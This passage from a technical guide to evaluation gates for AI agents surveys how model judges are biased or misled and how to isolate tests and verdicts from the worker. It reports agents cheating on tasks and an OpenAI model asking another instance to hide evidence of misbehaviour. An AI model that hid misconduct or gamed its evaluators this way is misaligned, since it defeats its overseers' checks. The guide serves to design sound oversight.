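| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures robust. The lowest figure depends on METR having detected the cheating, and excluding the runs with cheating removed all data for several of the most informative long tasks. A gate that can't detect cheating records it as success, as in the last row.

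The builder can reduce the risk by storing the tests, criteria and verdicts outside the environment where the worker runs programs. When the worker submits its work, the harness copies only the requested files into a clean environment and runs the tests there. The worker may know the criteria, which help it do the right task, but the test cases and expected answers should stay hidden. The evaluating model doesn't need write access to the verdicts either. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, six model roles can propose claims and checks, but only ordinary software holds the records and computes the verdicts.

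The worker should also have no private channel to the evaluator. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to instruct another instance to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported them.

A builder can check the permissions by running a harmless program with the worker's access rights and confirming that it can't read a hidden test or change a test, a criterion or a verdict. The harness can also compare the hashes of these files before and after each run.

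A contract can give someone control over an evaluator's verdict, just as file permissions can. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but cautions readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

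### Earlier verdicts on the same work

When an agent resubmits rejected work, the harness may show the evaluator that this is the third attempt and the last one scored 2 out of 5. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how this kind of history affects the next score. Eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, it also saw an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers picked at random from below the pass mark.

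Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw the invented history. The share of texts that reached the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 with GPT-4.1, but two of the Llama models showed no clear change. The effect was weakest for code review. Neither asking the judge for written reasoning nor warning it to disregard the history reduced the overall effect.

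A gate with this bias becomes stricter once it has rejected something. If it wrongly rejects 10% of correct work on the first attempt and the earlier rejection adds 14 percentage points, it will reject 24% of correct retries. The formulas for repeated attempts assumed that this rate stays the same.

An earlier verdict can also make an error persist. In a second test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, on classification data from industry, a wrong label in the history blocked 48% of error corrections and changed about 10% of the judge's correct answers to that label.

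Verdicts on other work can also influence an evaluator. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the facts of past cases and their recorded outcomes separately, and found that the two moved a new decision in opposite directions. Strong facts in past cases made the new case look weaker by contrast. An evaluator that judges ten reports in one conversation may therefore give different verdicts if the order changes.

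The harness still has to keep old verdicts to count attempts and to confirm that the worker has fixed a known defect. It can pass the defect to the evaluator without the verdict, for example by adding the criterion "the population figure for the fourth city is from 2025". To test the evaluator, the builder can repeat the experiment on a small scale by attaching random earlier scores to the same items and checking whether the new scores change.

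### Pressure to finish

An evaluator may learn that the run is almost out of time, or that a rejection will delay a delivery. Either fact could influence its verdict, though neither is evidence of whether the work is correct.

The nearest experimental evidence concerns a different kind of pressure, which comes from telling a judge what its scores will lead to. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) had three models label the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. In some conditions, an added sentence stated a consequence of the scores, such as retraining or shutting down the model that had written the responses. In 58 of 72 comparisons, the judge labeled no more responses unsafe with that sentence than without it, and usually fewer.

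The largest shift came from a version of DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 23.3% of a set of subtly harmful responses instead of 33.1%. In that case, the added sentence stated that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users, which should have made a careful judge stricter. A keyword search of this judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments, so a builder who reads only the reasoning would not notice the bias.

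Most of the shifts were smaller than this one, and Gupta and colleagues didn't test deadlines or agent work, though their results make it plausible that pressure to finish has a similar effect. Withholding the deadline and remaining budget from the evaluator is easy in any case, because it doesn't need either. The harness can enforce both, and when time runs out it can record the work as "undecided" and stop. To check whether a particular evaluator is affected, a builder can add a sentence about a deadline to half of a set of test items, then repeat the test with the halves swapped.

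### The underlying model

The last kind of independence, and the one people usually mean, is using a different model. An evaluator that runs on the same model as the agent can fail on the same items and may favour that model's output, so a second model seems likely to improve the evaluation. Song (2026) tested how much it adds in *When Does a Second Model Help?*

The material was 30 documents and programs in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all of them and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. The types were factual errors, contradictions, problems with real-world use, things a reader could misunderstand, and omissions. Song compared ten ways of reviewing this material and used each one three times per item, for a total of 900 sessions.

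In four of the ten conditions, Claude reviewed its own work. In the other six, the reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, each tested with and without the original request. The F1 scores below combine the share of planted errors that a review finds with the share of its findings that match a planted error. A score is high only when both shares are high.

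| Reviewer | With the original request | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 27.1% | Not tested |
| Claude, second review in the same session | 21.7% | Not tested |
| Claude, new session | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |

The reviewer scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the same session, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reviewer in the new session also didn't see the request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing sessions. Of the nine other conditions, only a second review in the same session differed significantly from the new session. It scored lower, so asking the same reviewer to look again gave no benefit. The weakest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work in the same session.

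In the strongest result, pairs of reviews found more errors when the reviews came from different models. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 64 (42.7%). The gain of 14 percentage points was significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). Only 35 of the 85 errors were found by both models. Both missed the other 65, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total to just 58.0%.

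The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, rather than from the difference between the models. Its single review in this comparison found 64 errors, as many as Claude's two reviews together. Song also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, on the 29 items for which all the reviews had succeeded. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that was not significant.

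The study also has only one author and has not been peer reviewed. The records of Claude's own reviews contain no raw model output. In one run of the same-session reviews, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song excluded that run, along with 14 failed calls to the outside models, and treats Claude's remaining records as unverified.

The scoring is also open to doubt, because a program matched the findings to the planted errors partly by comparing keywords in Korean, and nobody checked the matches by hand. In the run that supplied the main comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Claude's results also varied widely, from 29 to 56 errors per run. Even so, every mixed pair that Song formed from the three runs found more errors (44.7 to 56.7%) than any pair of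 Claude reviews (30.0 to 42.7%). On older public data from another benchmark, the mixed pair showed no detectable advantage.

The kind of work may also matter. Claude in a new session scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 37.2%), while GPT-5.4 scored much higher on the tutorials (42.1% against 24.5%). Song did not test these differences for significance.

The evidence supports adding a capable second model when one is available, but not using a weaker model just because it is different. A builder can check the benefit by running both kinds of pair on the same planted errors, with the same number of reviews. That comparison should include the pair of two strong outside reviews, which may do just as well.

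### How much the evaluator should see

Several of these remedies take information away from the evaluator, which can make it miss successful work. When *Gaming the Judge* removed the agents' original reasoning from the records, most judges recognized fewer of the real successes, probably because a click or a typed word is hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was trying to do. The largest drop was about 13 percentage points. Other measures that made judges harder to mislead had the same side effect, so they seem to have made the judges stricter without making them much better at telling good work from bad.

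A stricter judge can still be worth using at a gate, as in the earlier example of a 50-step run, but only if correct work gets through on a later attempt. A judge that can't tell from the material it is given whether the work succeeded will keep rejecting it. The judge in the file storage tests had this problem because it couldn't see the storage service, and showing it more of the worker's reasoning would not have fixed that.

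An evaluator may not check the reasoning it is shown. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), models evaluated solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning. They often solved the problem themselves, confirmed the answer, and then missed the flaw or invented a justification for it. This matters little if only the answer goes to the next step, but it matters a good deal for a plan or a report because later work depends on the argument.

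Withholding the original request from the evaluator is a different matter from withholding the worker's reasoning. In Song's experiment, withholding the request raised both Gemini models' scores by two to three points and barely changed GPT-5.4's. Song did not test these changes for statistical significance, and the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. More importantly, the errors were planted in items that otherwise fulfilled the request, so the experiment can't show what happens when flawless work answers the wrong question, an error that an evaluator can catch only by reading the request.

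A sensible default is to give the evaluator the original request, the criteria, the finished work and direct access to the evidence, but withhold the worker's conversation and reasoning. If the evaluator can't follow what the worker did, the harness can pass on the worker's account as a list of claims to check. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* works this way, turning each run into claims and then running checks on them. In the library example, the evaluator can use the claim "the spending figure is in the second table on this page" to find the figure, but it still has to open the page and read the table.

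The builder can measure the trade-off by having the evaluator judge the same set of correct and wrong work twice, with and without the worker's explanation. If the explanation mainly leads the evaluator to accept more correct work, it belongs in the evaluator's input. If it also leads the evaluator to accept more wrong work, giving the evaluator better access to the evidence is probably the safer way to reduce false rejections.

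| Property | Sign that it is missing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate conversation | Wrong work scores higher when the question follows it in the same conversation | Start a new conversation for every verdict |
| Direct access to evidence | The verdict changes when only the worker's description changes | Let the evaluator open the files, pages and services itself |
| Separate authorship of criteria | Criteria written afresh from the original request differ from those in use | Have someone other than the worker write them, and control later changes |
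| No write access | A program with the worker's permissions can change a test, a criterion or a verdict | Store these elsewhere and test a clean copy of the work |
| Hidden test cases | Work passes the gate's tests but fails new tests of the same criteria | Show the worker the criteria, but not the cases or expected answers |
| No sight of earlier verdicts | Scores move when a random earlier score appears in the input | Keep verdicts in the harness and pass on known defects as criteria |
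| No pressure to finish | Scores move when the input mentions a deadline or consequences | Let the harness enforce deadlines and budgets |
| Different model | Repeated reviews by the same model miss errors that another model finds | Add a second model that is at least as capable, and measure the pair |

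## When the evaluator makes the same mistakes as the agent

In Song's experiment, the best pair of reviews from two different models still missed 65 of the 150 planted errors. A second evaluator improves a gate only when it rejects wrong work that the first accepted, so it helps less when the two often make the same mistakes.

### Three reasons for accepting wrong work

Suppose the library agent enters a city's planned budget as its actual spending, and a model judge approves the figure. The judge may misinterpret the same term, for instance by taking "adopted budget" to mean what the city spent. Two systems have correlated errors when they make errors on the same items more often than chance would predict. If the judge is the same model as the agent, it may also show self-preference, rating its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. Or it may be lenient and approve most work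 that is fluent and plausible.

| Cause | What the judge accepts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated errors | The mistakes it would make itself, whoever made them | Evidence from outside both models |
| Self-preference | Its own output more often than equally good output from others | A different model as judge |
| Leniency | Most wrong work, whoever wrote it | Stricter criteria that each require evidence |

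To find the cause, the builder can collect answers from several models, including the judge, remove the names and have the judge rate them all. A lenient judge accepts most wrong answers from every model. If the judge accepts more of its own wrong answers than of other models', the cause could be self-preference or correlated errors, because a model is especially likely to repeat its own mistakes. Including correct answers helps to separate these two causes, because self-preference should favour the judge's own answers whether they are right or wrong. If the judge favours its own answers more when they are wrong, that suggests self-preference is not the only cause.

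### What a second evaluator adds

In the earlier single-gate example, the worker got 10% of its attempts wrong, and the gate accepted 20% of wrong work and rejected 10% of correct work. A 50-step run succeeded about 30% of the time. Suppose the harness adds a second evaluator with the same error rates and accepts a piece only if both evaluators do.

Let c be the chance that the second evaluator accepts a wrong piece that the first has already accepted. Both accept a wrong piece with probability pc. If their false rejections are independent, both accept a correct piece with probability (1 − r)². The chance that an accepted piece is wrong becomes

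q = epc / (epc + (1 − e)(1 − r)²)

| Evaluators | Wrong work accepted | Correct work accepted | Attempts per step | 50-step runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 90% | 1.20 | 30% |
| Two, with independent errors (c = 0.20) | 4% | 81% | 1.36 | 76% |
| Two, with c = 0.60 and independent false rejections | 12% | 81% | 1.35 | 44% |
| Two, with c = 1 and independent false rejections | 20% | 81% | 1.34 | 26% |
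| Two, with identical verdicts | 20% | 90% | 1.20 | 30% |

If the two evaluators make independent errors, the second raises the success rate by 46 percentage points. If the second accepts 60% of the wrong work that the first accepted, the gain falls to 14 points. By the same rule as for a single gate, the second evaluator adds nothing when c reaches 0.90 and lowers the success rate above that.

In every row, each evaluator on its own accepts 20% of wrong work and rejects 10% of correct work, so measuring the evaluators separately can't show which row applies.

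### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the agreement was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, which would mark two models wrong together when both were right.

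This 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both have failed. It doesn't measure how often both fail, so it is not the c of the example above. Suppose an evaluator solves each question itself and accepts the worker's answer if the two match. If the evaluator fails on half of the questions that the worker gets wrong, and picks the worker's wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it will accept 30% of the worker's wrong answers.

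Models from the same company agreed more on their errors. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more. Choosing an evaluator from another company therefore doesn't ensure that its errors will differ from the agent's. Two accurate models still make fewer errors in total, even if a larger share of those errors coincide.

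Kim and colleagues also had some models judge others, using each judge's own answers as the answer key. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked an error as correct whenever it had made the same one. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own were wrong. A gate with a weak evaluator of this kind will reject some of a stronger worker's correct work.

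Adding more models doesn't make their verdicts independent. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of this agreement is error.

### The precedent of Knight and Leveson

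Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that the majority of versions produce. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

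Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million simulated inputs and checked the results against a carefully tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of inputs. Yet eight programs failed together on some inputs, and a statistical test rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

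On average, a single version failed on 700 inputs per million and a voting group of three failed on 40, so voting made failures about 18 times rarer. If three equally reliable versions had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on only about 1.5 inputs per million, making failures almost 500 times rarer than with a single version.

These joint failures often came from different faults, some in unrelated parts of the programs. Similarly, two judges can both approve the budget figure when one misses the word "planned" and the other treats official figures as audited. The builder has to compare their verdicts on work known to be wrong, because comparing their explanations would not reveal that they fail on the same work.

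Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the students had followed no common development standards and had tested too little. His own group's experiment had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed from six versions before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. They found no evidence that the Los Angeles study had tested whether versions fail independently. A NASA experiment had tested this with 20 versions, developed by a method closely related to that of Avizienis's group, and it also rejected independence. Nobody had run a controlled comparison to find out whether a stricter process would reduce the overlap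 in failures.

Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected to counting a failure whenever most versions failed, because if their outputs differed, the system would detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output has also failed. That is true of a missile interceptor, but a gate can often stop safely when its evaluators disagree. Joseph's objection doesn't apply when both evaluators wrongly accept the work, because their verdicts match even if their reasons differ.

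*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with AI agents and the same specification. The failures again clustered, with a few kinds of bug recurring across versions. Combining versions still improved reliability on average, so correlated errors reduce the benefit of a second opinion but don't necessarily remove it.

### When preferring one's own work is justified

When a model prefers its own answer, that answer may be correct. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they knew the correct answers, in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025). Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders and without model names.

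Qwen2.5-72B judged pairs of mathematics answers in which one answer was its own and exactly one was correct. When it chose its own answer, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. These figures can both be true because its own answer was seldom the wrong one. In the terms used for gates, 97% corresponds to 1 − q and 86% to p. A builder who looks only at the 97% would think the judge reliable, although it misses most of its own mistakes.

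Writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency. However, the 86% doesn't measure favouritism alone, because a model that made an algebra mistake may find the same mistake convincing in anyone's answer.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separated preference from quality by comparing answers of roughly equal quality to 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point out of ten. The researchers measured how often each of 20 other models chose its own answer regardless of which answer was shown first, then subtracted how often it chose an equally good answer from a third party in the same way.

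Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three were close to neutral. The bias ranged from 31 percentage points in favour of its own answers for LongCat-Flash-Chat to 23 points against them for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two models assigned the equal scores, so answers scored as equal may still differ in quality. Human experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal 80% of the time in a check on deliberately difficult cases. The bias fell by 31.5% on average when the strongly biased judges compared the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity.

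### A stronger preference for wrong answers

In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged its own answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

Most of this was leniency. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, the models accepted about 74% of wrong answers and 81% of correct ones. The ratio of these rates, p/(1 − r), is 0.91, so such a gate would reduce the odds of error by only 9%. False acceptance is probably less common for other material, since in a smaller comparison it was 22 to 34 percentage points higher for medical images than for everyday ones.

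Jin and colleagues also tested whether authorship mattered. They had all six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without telling them which model wrote each answer, and collected 122,364 judgments. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easily each model's errors passed, they found that every model's odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own.

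A further test of 7,200 judgments included equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. On average, the models accepted their own correct answers 10.5 percentage points more often than other models' correct answers, and their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers. The 7.1-point difference between these margins (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0) suggests that a general bias toward their own output can't fully explain why the models accept their own wrong answers more often. The difference varied widely between models. It was 26 points for Gemma-4, close to zero for two models and negative for another. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, which could be shared blind spots or the way a model phrases its answers.

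### A test that found no preference

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) had four mid-sized models write drafts under instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capitals or avoiding commas. For each of 85 drafts that broke an instruction, the researchers found an edit that fixed the violation according to the program. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in its original conversation, and a different model judged the same edit in a new conversation.

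Models rejected 15.3% of valid repairs to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of −12.9 to +2.7, so the test found no sign that models defend their own drafts, though it can't rule out a small effect. The comparison also mixes the effect of authorship with differences in how strict the models are, because the other model always came from a different family and rejection rates among these models ranged from 9% to 44%.

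These results probably differ because the judges needed different things to decide. Guey and Bougault's models could see the instruction, the draft and the repair, and needed no other knowledge to recognize that the commas were gone. A model judging its own answer about a medical image or a hard mathematics problem has to use the same ability that failed when it answered. Yang and colleagues' everyday requests often had no single right answer, so the judgement could depend on taste, and models differ in whether they prefer their own writing.

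What the models are asked to do also matters. Accepting a specific repair is easier than finding a defect unaided. This may be why the models that wrote these drafts accepted corrections, while GPT-5 rated its own patches too generously in Khullar and colleagues' experiment.

No study has varied only the available evidence across all these tasks, but a small experiment by Jin and colleagues supports the explanation. Five models judged statements about whether the centre of a marked region lay left or right of the middle of an image, or above or below it. They gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when given the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when given the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant. Even with the right coordinate, the models failed in 43% of attempts when they only had to compare a number with the midpoint, so a program should make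 such comparisons.

### Signs of shared errors in a running system

An unusually high approval rate is a warning if the worker is known to make mistakes. Suppose inspections show that 10% of its attempts are wrong, yet the gate accepts 98% of all attempts. Correct work can account for at most 90 of those 98 points, so the gate must be accepting at least 80% of the wrong attempts. If A is the share of attempts accepted, the general rule is

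p ≥ (A − (1 − e)) / e

The builder needs an estimate of e from outside the gate. Otherwise the high approval rate may only mean that the worker is good.

Another sign is a verdict that repeats the worker's argument. For example, the judge of the library report may write, as the worker did, that a spending figure is reliable because it comes from the city's official budget. If the judge has read the worker's notes, it may have copied the argument. To check, the builder can run the judge again without the notes. If the same argument comes back, both probably tend to treat official budget figures as reliable.

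The clearest sign is a defect that nobody notices until later work depends on it. If both evaluators approve the budget figure and a librarian in that city finds the mistake after publication, that is a confirmed joint false acceptance. The harness should log each such defect and the gates it passed. Repeated defects of the same kind, such as several cities' budgets being entered as spending, suggest a shared misunderstanding that a new check could address.

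Repeating the review may not expose the problem. In Jin and colleagues' study, models revised their answers over five rounds using their own verdicts. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the answers that started out wrong were still wrong at the end but accepted by the model. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

### Adding another model

Using a different model as the evaluator removes direct self-preference, but that model may still make the same error as the worker because it shares the worker's false beliefs or is misled by its reasoning. Wang, Lou and colleagues tested reviewers in *Chain-of-Models* (2026) on multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue in the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B answered first, then a second model read its reasoning and gave the final answer.

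| Reviewer | Cue | Reviewer answering alone | After reading Qwen's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | "Most people chose this option" | 87.5% | 40.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | "Experts recommend this option" | 82.0% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5 | The user's own opinion | 88.5% | 89.0% |

Kimi-K2.5 was the best model at resisting the first two cues when it worked alone, but apparently not after it read an argument that followed them. GPT-4o was the best reviewer for both cues, with 88.7% and 82.8% correct. When the cue was the user's opinion, it scored 64.0%, slightly below the 65.5% that Qwen reached without a reviewer. A builder therefore has to test a candidate reviewer in that role and on the worker's actual output, because the candidate's own scores on the task may be misleading.

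Choosing the best reviewer for each kind of cue raised accuracy to 88.4%, compared with 82.4% for the best single reviewer and 80.5% with no reviewer. This method requires advance information about which cue is present, which is seldom available to a harness. The study also found that a reviewer from the same model family helped only modestly, but a smaller model gave the first answer in that pair, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of family.

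### Checking against outside evidence

If two models share a false belief, asking either of them to think again is unlikely to correct it. Jin and colleagues took 1,503 wrong answers and had the models that gave them answer the same questions again in new conversations, without seeing their earlier answers. Only 8.3% of the new answers were correct, and about three quarters repeated the original error or were compatible with it. Used as a check, this method accepted 83 to 95% of wrong answers, more than asking the model directly did.

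Their alternative, MirageCheck, looks for an observation that would prove an answer wrong. After a model accepts an answer, it answers the question again from scratch to produce a rival answer. It then writes a neutral question about the image based on how the two answers differ, such as whether a shadow lies in the left or the right lung. A new conversation, given only the image and this question, records an observation. A further call matches the observation to one of the two answers without being told which was the original. The acceptance stands only if the observation supports the original answer.

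Averaged over the five datasets, this lowered the acceptance of wrong answers from 73% to 40% and of correct answers from about 84% to 62%. The ratio p/(1 − r) improved from 0.87 to 0.64, so the method did more than make the judge stricter, but it was still a weak gate. On the hardest dataset, it distinguished right from wrong no better than direct questioning. The paper gives the method's advantage over the best competing method as 14.6 percentage points in one place and 19.4 in another.

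The library gate can use stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a model's visual judgment. The evaluator can open the city's audited accounts, and a program can compare their total with the figure in the spreadsheet. If the amounts differ, the harness rejects the figure, even if every model treats budgets as records of actual spending. The second source has to be independent, because three web pages that copied the same wrong number would mislead both the worker and the check.

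### Measuring joint false acceptance

The builder can measure the overlap by giving both evaluators the same wrong work and counting how many pieces both accept. With 100 wrong pieces and the error rates from the earlier example, the expected count is 4 if their errors are independent, 12 if c is 0.60, and 20 if they always give the same verdict.

The evaluators' disagreement rate in ordinary use is a poor substitute, because most of the work is correct. They would disagree on 19.4% of all attempts if their errors were independent, and on 17.8% if c were 0.60. The builder could easily overlook that difference, even though the success rate of a 50-step run falls from 76% to 44%.

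A test with 100 pieces still gives only a rough estimate. If both evaluators accept 12, the true joint rate could be from about 6 to 20%, and the success rate from 26 to 65%. With 48 joint acceptances in 400 pieces, the range for the success rate narrows to about 35 to 54%. Testing becomes impractical for very rare failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

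The test needs some of the worker's own mistakes as well as planted ones, because planted mistakes alone would make the evaluators look more independent than they are. Two models may both notice a pair of swapped figures yet accept a misunderstanding that both are prone to.

### Sampling by people

People can find shared errors that no existing check covers by inspecting a random sample of the work that every evaluator accepted. Reviewing only the cases where evaluators disagree saves time, but it misses any error that they all accepted. The reviewers should reach their own conclusions from the original sources before they see the models' verdicts or explanations.

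The sample has to be larger than for a single gate, because fewer wrong pieces get through. Among 500 accepted pieces in the example, inspectors should find about 3 wrong ones if the evaluators' errors are independent and about 8 if c is 0.60. The overlap also differs from pair to pair, so Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating every combination of judge and judged model on known answers.

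## After a rejection: retry, go back, repair or stop

When a gate rejects a piece of work, the harness has to determine where the next attempt starts and what to change. Retrying the same step works when the error happened by chance, but not when the saved state already contains the error or the plan specifies the wrong task, because the next attempt then starts with the same fault.

### Choosing the next move

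In the library example, the right move depends on how the error arose.

| Cause of the rejection | Library example | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| A small defect in otherwise sound work | The report misspells a city's name | Repair the current version |
| A slip in this attempt | The agent mixed up the rows of two cities | Retry from the same checkpoint |
| An error in the accepted state | The research gate passed a figure for the wrong year | Go back to a checkpoint from before the error |
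| A wrong plan or task description | The plan says to look up each city's budget | Correct the plan, then redo the work that relied on it |
| A step the agent can't do | One city hasn't published its 2025 accounts | Stop and hand over to a person |

For all but small defects, the harness can look for the cause in a fixed order. It first runs the failed criterion on the checkpoint where the work began. If the error is already there, a retry from that checkpoint can't remove it. If the checkpoint is clean, the evaluator compares the defect with the plan. An agent that entered budget figures because the plan specified them will do so again on a retry. If neither the checkpoint nor the plan explains the error, the harness retries from the same checkpoint. A second rejection for the same reason suggests that the error isn't random, so the harness should go back to the plan before it uses up the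 remaining attempts.

A corrected plan has to pass the same gate as the original plan. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, new plans typically kept the assumption that had caused the problem, so the evaluator should check that assumption specifically.

### Repairing in place or going back

Repairing the current version keeps all the work done so far, but also any damage. Zhuang and colleagues compared repair with going back on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of 5 to 12 criteria. After every submission, a program told the agent the first criterion it had failed. A run ended when the agent succeeded or when the program reported the same criterion five times in a row. With GPT-5.4, agents that kept repairing the current state completed 62.2% of the tasks. Agents that could also return to an earlier checkpoint completed 87.8%.

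The researchers then took 50 runs in which repair had failed and made two copies of each. Both copies got the same prompt to try a different approach, but only one could go back. Of the copies that could only continue, 8% recovered, compared with 30% of those that could go back.

One task shows where the difference comes from. An agent had to fix a library that reads astronomical images, then build a catalogue of image files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It fixed the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. The agent that continued from there made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted after each failure got the original files back every time but lost its repairs to the library, and none of its 26 restarts met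 every criterion. The agent that could go back returned to just before it built the catalogue. It kept the repaired library, recovered the original files and passed.

Restarting can be worse than continuing. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents completed 78.7% of tasks when they continued, 70.8% when they restarted with notes from earlier attempts, and 83.1% when they could go back. On the engineering tasks, the advantage of going back was small for short runs and grew as runs got longer, presumably because a longer run has more correct work to lose.

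Whether the harness retries, goes back or repairs the work, the new version has to pass every check in the gate again, because a change that satisfies one criterion can break another.

### Why retries need a cap

Suppose the worker can't do a step at all, and the gate accepts 20% of wrong work. The chance that at least one wrong attempt gets through rises from 20% with one attempt to 67% with five (1 − 0.8^5) and 89% with ten. These figures assume that each attempt gives the gate an independent chance to make a mistake. A checking program that receives the same wrong file five times will return the same result each time, but an agent that changes its work after each rejection keeps producing new errors that the gate can miss.

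In practice, the harness has no list of the steps that the worker can't do. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 steps are impossible for the worker, and that each attempt at one of the other 900 has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The gate accepts 20% of wrong work and rejects 10% of correct work. The harness retries only work that the gate rejects.

| Attempt | Correct pieces accepted | Wrong pieces accepted | Share of these acceptances that are wrong |
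|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 729 | 38 | 5% |
| 2 | 124 | 19 | 13% |
| 3 | 21 | 13 | 39% |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 74% |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 93% |

The gate is equally strict on every attempt, but most of the possible steps pass early, so impossible ones make up a growing share of the steps being retried. If a wrong acceptance does as much harm as a correct one does good, a third attempt is worth making but a fourth isn't. If it does four times as much harm, the harness should stop after the second attempt.

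*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this pattern in real models. The models wrote solutions to short programming problems until one passed a limited set of tests, and the accepted solution was then checked against a much larger set. The false positive rate rose with the number of attempts, because the easy problems passed early and the hard ones remained. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even though the attempts carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty for wrong solutions, the best number of attempts was zero. The best limit varied between models, and for some the false positive rate rose slowly enough to justify many more attempts.

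Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the same situation. In the notation used earlier, an attempt passes with probability s = ep + (1 − e)(1 − r), and a share q of accepted work is wrong. The chance that N attempts lead to a correct accepted result is

S_N = (1 − q)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

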